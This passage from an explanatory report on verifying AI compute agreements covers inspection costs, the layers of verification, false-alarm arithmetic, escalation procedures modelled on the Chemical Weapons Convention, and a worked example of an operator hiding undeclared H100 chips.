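In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the US committee that reviews foreign investments notes that the companies say only that they "believe" each company "should" take these steps. The former official writes that any government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise.

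On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. Even an AAL-1 audit takes weeks, so the committees may have little more than a signed contract to review in January.

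### The price of inspecting 100 sites

The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, which would cover all of the agency's work, not just its work on AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald doubt this would fully make up for the agency's lack of resources. They suggest that BIS accredit private auditors to do some of the checking, but no such system exists yet.

Remote location checks are fairly cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers that measure signal delay.

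For visits, the IAEA offers a benchmark for staffing, with 280 inspectors in 2021. Its budget is a less useful guide to the price of a visit, because it also has to pay for such things as laboratories that analyse nuclear material. An estimate for data centres therefore has to start from assumptions. The ones in this table are round numbers for illustration and don't come from a trial:

| Assumption | Value |
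|---|---|
| Size of team | 4 inspectors |
| Time per inspector per visit | 3 days on site, 2 days travelling, 2.5 days preparing and writing the report |
| Time each inspector has for visits | 150 days a year, enough for 20 visits |
| Cost of an inspector, including training and overheads | $250,000 a year |
| Travel expenses | $3,000 per inspector per visit |
| Central office, with lawyers, analysts and a secure chip database | $5 million a year |

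If each team examined 300 chips, every inspector would cover the equivalent of 1,500 chips a year. That is somewhat more than the 1,000 that Shavit guessed. The assumptions lead to these costs:

| | Once a year | Four times a year | Twelve times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to 100 sites | 100 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Inspector-days on site | 1,200 | 4,800 | 14,400 |
| Inspectors needed | 20 | 80 | 240 |
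| Inspectors' pay and overheads | $5 million | $20 million | $60 million |
| Travel | $1.2 million | $4.8 million | $14.4 million |
| Central office | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Total | $11.2 million | $29.8 million | $79.4 million |
| Cost per site | $112,000 | $298,000 | $794,000 |

Monthly visits cost about seven times as much as annual ones but, if the dates are random, raise the chance of arriving during an unrecorded 29-day run from 8% to about 63%. Visiting monthly would require almost as many inspectors as the IAEA had and cost an amount equal to 18% of the BIS budget request. But a year of monthly visits would add only about 0.02% to the cost of building a 100 MW site, which is about $3.8 billion based on Epoch AI's estimate of construction costs.

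The verifier could reduce the cost by making most visits shorter. Suppose each site has one full visit a year and eleven light ones, in which two inspectors spend a day on site, two days travelling and a day on paperwork. The scheme would then need about 79 inspectors and cost about $33 million, not much more than four full visits a year. On light visits, inspectors could check whether a cluster was running and whether the chips had moved, but they would have little time for interviews or following up discrepancies.

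If competition from AI companies pushed up salaries so that each inspector cost $500,000, the bill for twelve full visits would rise to about $139 million. Most inspectors wouldn't have to be AI researchers, since people who already audit computer security or maintain servers could learn to count and test chips.

Auditing what the chips were used for would cost extra. If ten developers each needed an AAL-3 audit at an assumed $5 million a year, the audits would add $50 million a year. Finding enough auditors could be harder than funding them. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on independent assessments of frontier AI safety. Apollo had roughly 15 to 20 employees at the time of that estimate, so a team of six would have been at least 30% of its staff.

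### What the operator pays

The operator has to prepare its records and send people to accompany the inspectors. If this takes 20 staff-days per visit at $1,000 a day, monthly visits cost the operator $240,000 a year per site, on top of the verifier's own expenses.

Interruptions could cost much more. If an hour on one chip is worth $3, taking 300 eight-chip servers out of use for an hour to test 300 chips would cost the operator $7,200. Stopping a training run on all 100,000 chips for an hour would cost $300,000. Twelve such stops would cost $3.6 million a year, more than four times what the verifier spends on the site. They would still take up only 0.14% of the year, well below the 1% overhead that Shavit thought developers would accept. Inspectors could avoid most of the loss by testing servers that are already idle, but they would also need to test some randomly chosen busy servers between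 jobs.

The cost of exposing company secrets is harder to estimate. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier AI companies have already had research secrets stolen. Reuters reports that AI companies have discussed having employees watch embedded evaluators and barring evaluators from working for two companies at once. Both measures would make verification harder, because employees may speak less freely when a colleague is watching, and a ban on working for two companies would make it harder to staff evaluations with the few experts available.

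An operator can reduce its exposure by giving each person access only to what their task requires. For example, inspectors can count chips without seeing any code, and the auditors who read code don't need to know the building's layout. Companies use similar arrangements during mergers, when a separate "clean team" studies confidential documents and takes no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest.

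More frequent visits can also expose a site to more people. If a different team of four came every month, 48 outsiders would see the site in a year. Sending the same four people each time would protect secrets better, but they might become too friendly with the staff to ask awkward questions. The verifier could compromise by replacing one member of the team every three months. Only seven people would then visit in the first year, and nobody would stay on the team for long.

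## Combining methods and resolving discrepancies

Even a well-staffed inspectorate will miss some violations and suspect some honest operators. A second method can reduce either kind of error, but it helps much less if both methods can fail for the same reason.

### Six layers

Baker and colleagues define a layer as a set of similar methods that covers the whole job of verification, from checking reported training runs to finding hidden data centres. Each layer could in principle be enough to verify an agreement, so a verifier with three complete layers would still have one left if two failed.

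| Layer | What the verifier relies on | Failure it can survive | Readiness, according to Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of what they ran | Staff who keep quiet | Versions exist but are probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Devices compare traffic between chips with the declared work | Chips that send false reports | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
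| Sensors, with re-running of samples | Power and other readings match the declared work | False chip reports and encrypted traffic | Some technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations deliberately | Any faulty instrument | Usable with little preparation |
| Interviews | Employees contradict one another or the records | Staff who would never come forward | Usable with little preparation |
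| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | An operator that stops cooperating | Already in use for other treaties |

The three technical layers are weaker than the others for now, and Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around them until researchers make substantial progress. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security features of this kind. Engineers usually can't repair a flaw in the silicon after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

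A verifier could add taps and sensors to existing chips. But taps can't read encrypted traffic without the key, and sensors only allow an estimate of what the chips did. A more precise estimate might require one device per chip, which would mean millions of devices.

The other three layers depend on how many people know about a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its first Gemini models. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees privately read some of their company's declarations, so they can recognise false statements, and having them meet the verifier's staff regularly. Nobody knows how reliable this would be if only a small, loyal group knew about the violation. As AI takes over more engineering work, fewer people will know what a company is doing.

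Satellite images and financial audits don't count as layers of verification, because they either can't complete any part of the job alone or are too easy to get around. They can still make the layers more effective. For example, an operator that wants to hide a building from satellites may need unusual construction work, and each extra contractor hired for it could become a whistleblower.

### When checks fail together

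Suppose two checks each miss 30% of violations. If their failures are independent, the pair misses 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If they always fail on the same violations, the pair still misses 30%. The pair can miss less than 9% if each check tends to catch the violations the other misses.

A common set of logs is one reason that checks fail together. Suppose that in 20% of violations the operator falsifies its job logs well enough to defeat every check that uses them. For each check to miss 30% overall, it must also miss 12.5% of the other violations. If those remaining failures are independent, the two checks together miss

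0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125² ≈ 21%

A third check of the same logs would reduce this only to 20.2%, while a check that doesn't use the logs would reduce it to about 6%, even if it also missed 30% of violations.

Several of the six layers that Baker and colleagues call "largely independent" have common weaknesses. Taps and sensors may both send data to the same trusted cluster for analysis. Whistleblower programmes and interviews draw on the same employees. Within the first layer, attestation, location checks and signed reports all rely on the chip's secret key. The two inspections in the Super Micro case were hardly independent either, since the same man allegedly staged the replicas for both.

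A deliberate violator looks for a method that defeats every check it knows about. Researchers will therefore probably overstate how well the checks work together if they measure each one against randomly chosen violations and multiply the results. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some tests so that experts can find their flaws, and keeping others confidential.

### Most first alarms are false

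Imagine that a verifier checks 1,000 sites every month and only one of them is breaking the rules. The check catches the violator 80% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of honest sites. In an average month, it flags about 10 honest sites and 0.8 violators, so only about 7% of the flags are real:

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 999 × 0.01) ≈ 7%

Most flags would be false because honest sites outnumber the violator by 999 to one, not because the check is especially bad. With ten violators, about 45% of the flags would be real.

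The verifier can then apply a second, independent check to the flagged sites. If this check catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of honest sites, an average of 0.72 violators and 0.5 honest sites remain flagged each month, so about 59% of the remaining flagged sites are violators. A third independent check with the same error rates would raise this to about 96%.

| Rule for acting on a flag | Chance of catching the violator in a month | Honest sites flagged per month | Share of flags that are real |
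|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 80% | 10 | 7% |
| Either of two checks | 98% | 59 | 2% |
| Both checks | 72% | 0.5 | 59% |
| All three checks | 65% | 0.02 | 96% |

Requiring checks to agree protects honest operators but lets more violators through. The verifier should therefore use a sensitive check to decide where to look, and accuse an operator only when several checks agree. If a violation continues for a second month, the chance that both checks catch it in the same month rises from 72% to 92%, assuming each month's results are independent.

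Independence matters for false alarms too, because the same harmless software update may lead both checks to flag an honest site. If the second check wrongly flagged half of the honest sites that the first had flagged, instead of 5%, only about 13% of the remaining flags would be real.

Inefficient operators are especially likely to trigger false alarms. A verifier may assume that an operator's software uses its chips efficiently, so as to leave little room for hidden work. An honest operator with inefficient software will then seem to have used more chip time than its declared work needed. Baker and colleagues suggest offering such operators technical help, perhaps with compensation.

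### A ladder of responses

Since most first alarms are false, the verifier should start with a cheap and polite response. But it can't take too long, because the operator could finish the example training run in 29 days. These steps and time limits are illustrative:

| Step | Evidence that justifies it | Time limit | What the verifier may lose by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | One reading outside the expected range | 2 days | Temporary logs and the contents of chip memory |
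| Records request | An answer that doesn't explain the whole discrepancy | 5 days | Original job logs and messages |
| Remote check | Records that conflict with the reading or with one another | 1 day | The chance to see the work while it is running |
| Routine visit | A failed remote check, or a gap that only a visit can explain | 7 days | The position of equipment and the staff's memory of events |
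| Challenge inspection | A specific suspicion about a named place, supported by independent evidence | 2 days from notice to entry | Chips and storage that someone could move or wipe |
| Formal finding | Physical evidence or several independent checks, plus the operator's reply | 30 days | Time to respond before anyone uses or copies the model |

The first five steps could take 17 days, and a larger cluster could finish the run before the verifier receives the records. The verifier should therefore skip steps when the evidence is strong. To reduce the loss of evidence, its first query should include an order to preserve all logs, and it should already hold hashes of the logs so that it can detect changes.

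Baker and colleagues add two measures for difficult cases. In an emergency, the verifier could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. At $3 per chip-hour, switching off 80,000 chips would cost their owner almost $6 million a day, which would be hard to justify after a single alarm with a 7% chance of being real. Governments could impose partial penalties when the evidence remains ambiguous, so that a state can't escape punishment for many small violations by making each one hard to prove.

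### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules for moving from a question to an unwelcome visit. Its article *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* gives a state ten days to answer a request for clarification. In the United States, BIS passes the request to the facility, which must supply relevant information within five working days, according to the regulations on CustomsMobile. If the doubt remains 60 days after a state has asked the treaty's Executive Council for clarification, which is long enough to complete the example training run twice, that state can request a special session of all members.

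A member can also demand a challenge inspection without waiting for an answer. The Executive Council has 12 hours to block a frivolous or abusive request, but this takes a three-quarters majority. Otherwise the inspection goes ahead, under a timetable in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*:

| Stage | Limit |
|---|---|
| Notice before inspectors reach the country | At least 12 hours |
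| Host starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after they arrive |
| Inspectors reach the edge of the site | 36 hours after they arrive |
| Inspectors get inside | 108 hours after they arrive |
| Length of the inspection | 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more |

With the minimum notice, inspectors might have to wait five days to enter. At many declared facilities, they must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of arriving in the country and get inside after a briefing of at most three hours, which reduces the total to 39 hours. A compute agreement would need a timetable closer to the shorter one, since an operator can erase a log much faster than it can clean up a chemical plant.

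The host can protect its secrets through "managed access". It may remove papers, cover equipment or let inspectors choose a random share of the rooms to inspect, but it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing prohibited is there. Inspectors start with the least intrusive methods. A compute treaty couldn't copy all of these rules, because they also let the host log off its computers. Monitoring vehicles at the gate would help catch anyone removing chips, but inspectors would also have to monitor network connections, because data can leave through them.

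No member requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years. In *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greengarden (2020) described using the procedure as entering "uncharted territory". The treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), keeps preparing for one, and members have repeatedly asked it to improve its readiness (OPCW, 2025).

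Syria declared 26 chemical weapons sites after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, but more than 100 others may have been involved in its chemical weapons program, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Inspectors gained access to undeclared sites only after the government fell in 2024, and they have since found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets, according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

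The unused procedure may have deterred some violations, but nobody can measure how many. States may also hesitate to use it because they must name a site and explain their concern. The Executive Council later reviews whether they abused the right and, if they did, can consider making them pay part of the cost. A compute agreement could require a few of these inspections each year at randomly chosen sites, which would make them less of an accusation and keep inspectors in practice.

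In August 2025, a sample from an undeclared site in Syria tested positive for a chemical warfare agent. Inspectors followed up in January 2026 by returning and taking four more samples to clarify the result (OPCW, 2026). They could wait five months because such agents and their breakdown products can persist, whereas evidence about a training run may not last that long.

### A site that uses too much electricity

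Suppose an operator declares 80,000 H100-equivalents at one site. At roughly 1 MW per 1,000 H100-equivalents, the verifier expects the site to draw 80 MW. But the electricity company reports an average of 100 MW over the past 30 days, which is enough to run 100,000 H100-equivalents.

If the difference comes from 20,000 hidden H100s, those chips would need about 145 days at 40% utilisation to complete a 10^26 FLOP run on their own, so the verifier has time to work through the ladder. Under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the verifier would have to act much faster, because the chips could have finished a run of that size in about two weeks, before the monthly figure arrived.

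There are many innocent explanations:

| Possible explanation | Check that tests it |
|---|---|
| Some chips do less work per watt than an H100 | Recalculate the expected power from the models in the inventory, and attest a sample of the chips |
| Hot weather increased the power used for cooling | Compare separate meters for cooling and computers, and look at cooler months |
| The chips ran harder than the verifier assumed | Re-run a declared job on a few of them and measure their power |
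| Storage or ordinary servers use the same supply | Trace the circuits and measure each one |
| The operator used the wrong ratio to convert newer chips | Repeat the conversion using the speed of each model |
| New chips arrived after the last declaration | Compare delivery records and serial numbers with the declaration |
| The meter is faulty or also covers a neighbour | Test the meter and check what it supplies |

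The first explanation could account for the whole gap. The site would draw 100 MW with no undeclared chips if 23% of its declared capacity came from chips as inefficient as those at Huawei's Horinger site, which provide about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt.

The verifier sends a query and orders the operator to preserve its logs. Two days later, the operator attributes the gap to hot weather and some older chips. Its records show that 10,000 of the declared H100-equivalents are on chips that need 16 MW rather than 10 MW, which explains 6 MW of the gap. Data from a nearby weather station confirm that the month was unusually hot, and the cooling meters account for another 5 MW, leaving 9 MW unexplained.

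A remote check finds that every sampled chip is genuine and in the right place. This supports the inventory but can't rule out undeclared chips, so the verifier sends inspectors. They trace 3 MW to storage equipment and 6 MW to a locked hall, which the operator refuses to open because it contains a customer's confidential equipment.

The verifier now has a precise location, an unexplained power reading and a refusal, which together justify a challenge inspection. Inspectors watch the exits and enter the hall on day 14. They find 6,000 H100s that aren't in the inventory. The manufacturer's records show that the chips arrived 52 days earlier, before the operator's last declaration, so that declaration should have included them.

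Next, the inspectors have to find out whether the chips took part in a prohibited run. The operator's logs show only customer inference, but inspectors don't need to trust the logs to set an upper limit. Even at peak speed for all 52 days, the chips could have done no more than

6,000 × 10^15 × 52 × 86,400 ≈ 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP

Auditors have confirmed that the operator's largest declared run used 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If every hidden operation had gone into that run, the total would be 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP, still below the limit of 10^26. The verifier can therefore conclude that these chips did not push the run over the limit, though it would have to check separately for undeclared work at other sites.

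The formal finding is that the operator failed to declare 6,000 chips, and that inspectors found no evidence of a prohibited run. The operator corrects its declaration to 86,000 H100-equivalents and pays a penalty. The verifier visits more often for the next year. It also changes the site's expected power to 95 MW in normal weather, so that the older chips and storage don't set off the same alarm next month.

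If the operator had also refused the challenge inspection, the verifier couldn't have established what was in the hall. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can make refusal itself a violation, and that nuclear inspectors' governments may presume that a state that blocks verification is hiding something.

### Matching methods to a claim

A verifier can choose its methods in six steps:

1. **State the claim and the smallest violation that matters.** A limit on how many chips an operator owns requires a search for undeclared chips but no audit of their use, as Baker and colleagues point out.
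2. **Remove what doesn't need checking.** Scher and Thiergart would exclude sites that can't support a large training run. They also suggest limiting the data that can enter or leave a group of, say, 128 chips, so that it can still serve text to customers but can't usefully join a larger run.
3. **List every way the claim could be false, including undeclared chips and work, and assign a method to each.**
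4. **Decide whom the verifier can trust.** A regulator may accept a chipmaker's signature, while a rival state may need its own equipment. If the technology isn't ready, more physical access can often replace it, according to Scher and Thiergart.
5. **Set the interval to suit the shortest violation that matters, then spend the budget.** The verifier should first pay for one method per gap, then strengthen the weakest with a method that fails for a different reason.
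6. **Plan for false alarms.** The verifier should estimate how many there will be, reserve money to investigate them and agree on time limits before the first one. It should also test the whole system with simulated violations.

For three common claims, these steps might lead to the following choices:

| Claim | Trust and budget | Reasonable set of methods |
|---|---|---|
| A finished model used less than 10^25 FLOP | A regulator that can compel a company to cooperate; small budget | One audit that compares training records with a cloud company's bills, plus interviews |
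| Exported chips are still with the licensed buyer | Trust in the chipmaker but not the buyer; medium budget | Daily location checks, random return requests and a yearly visit, with more after an alarm |
| No one in a rival state is training above 10^26 FLOP | Little trust; large budget | A full chip count, a continuing search for hidden sites, monitoring on site, re-running of samples, protected whistleblowers and challenge inspections |

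The third set isn't available yet, because nobody has tested the monitoring at full scale against a state trying to defeat it. Until then, rival governments that need high confidence would have to accept a simpler rule, such as switching off the largest clusters.
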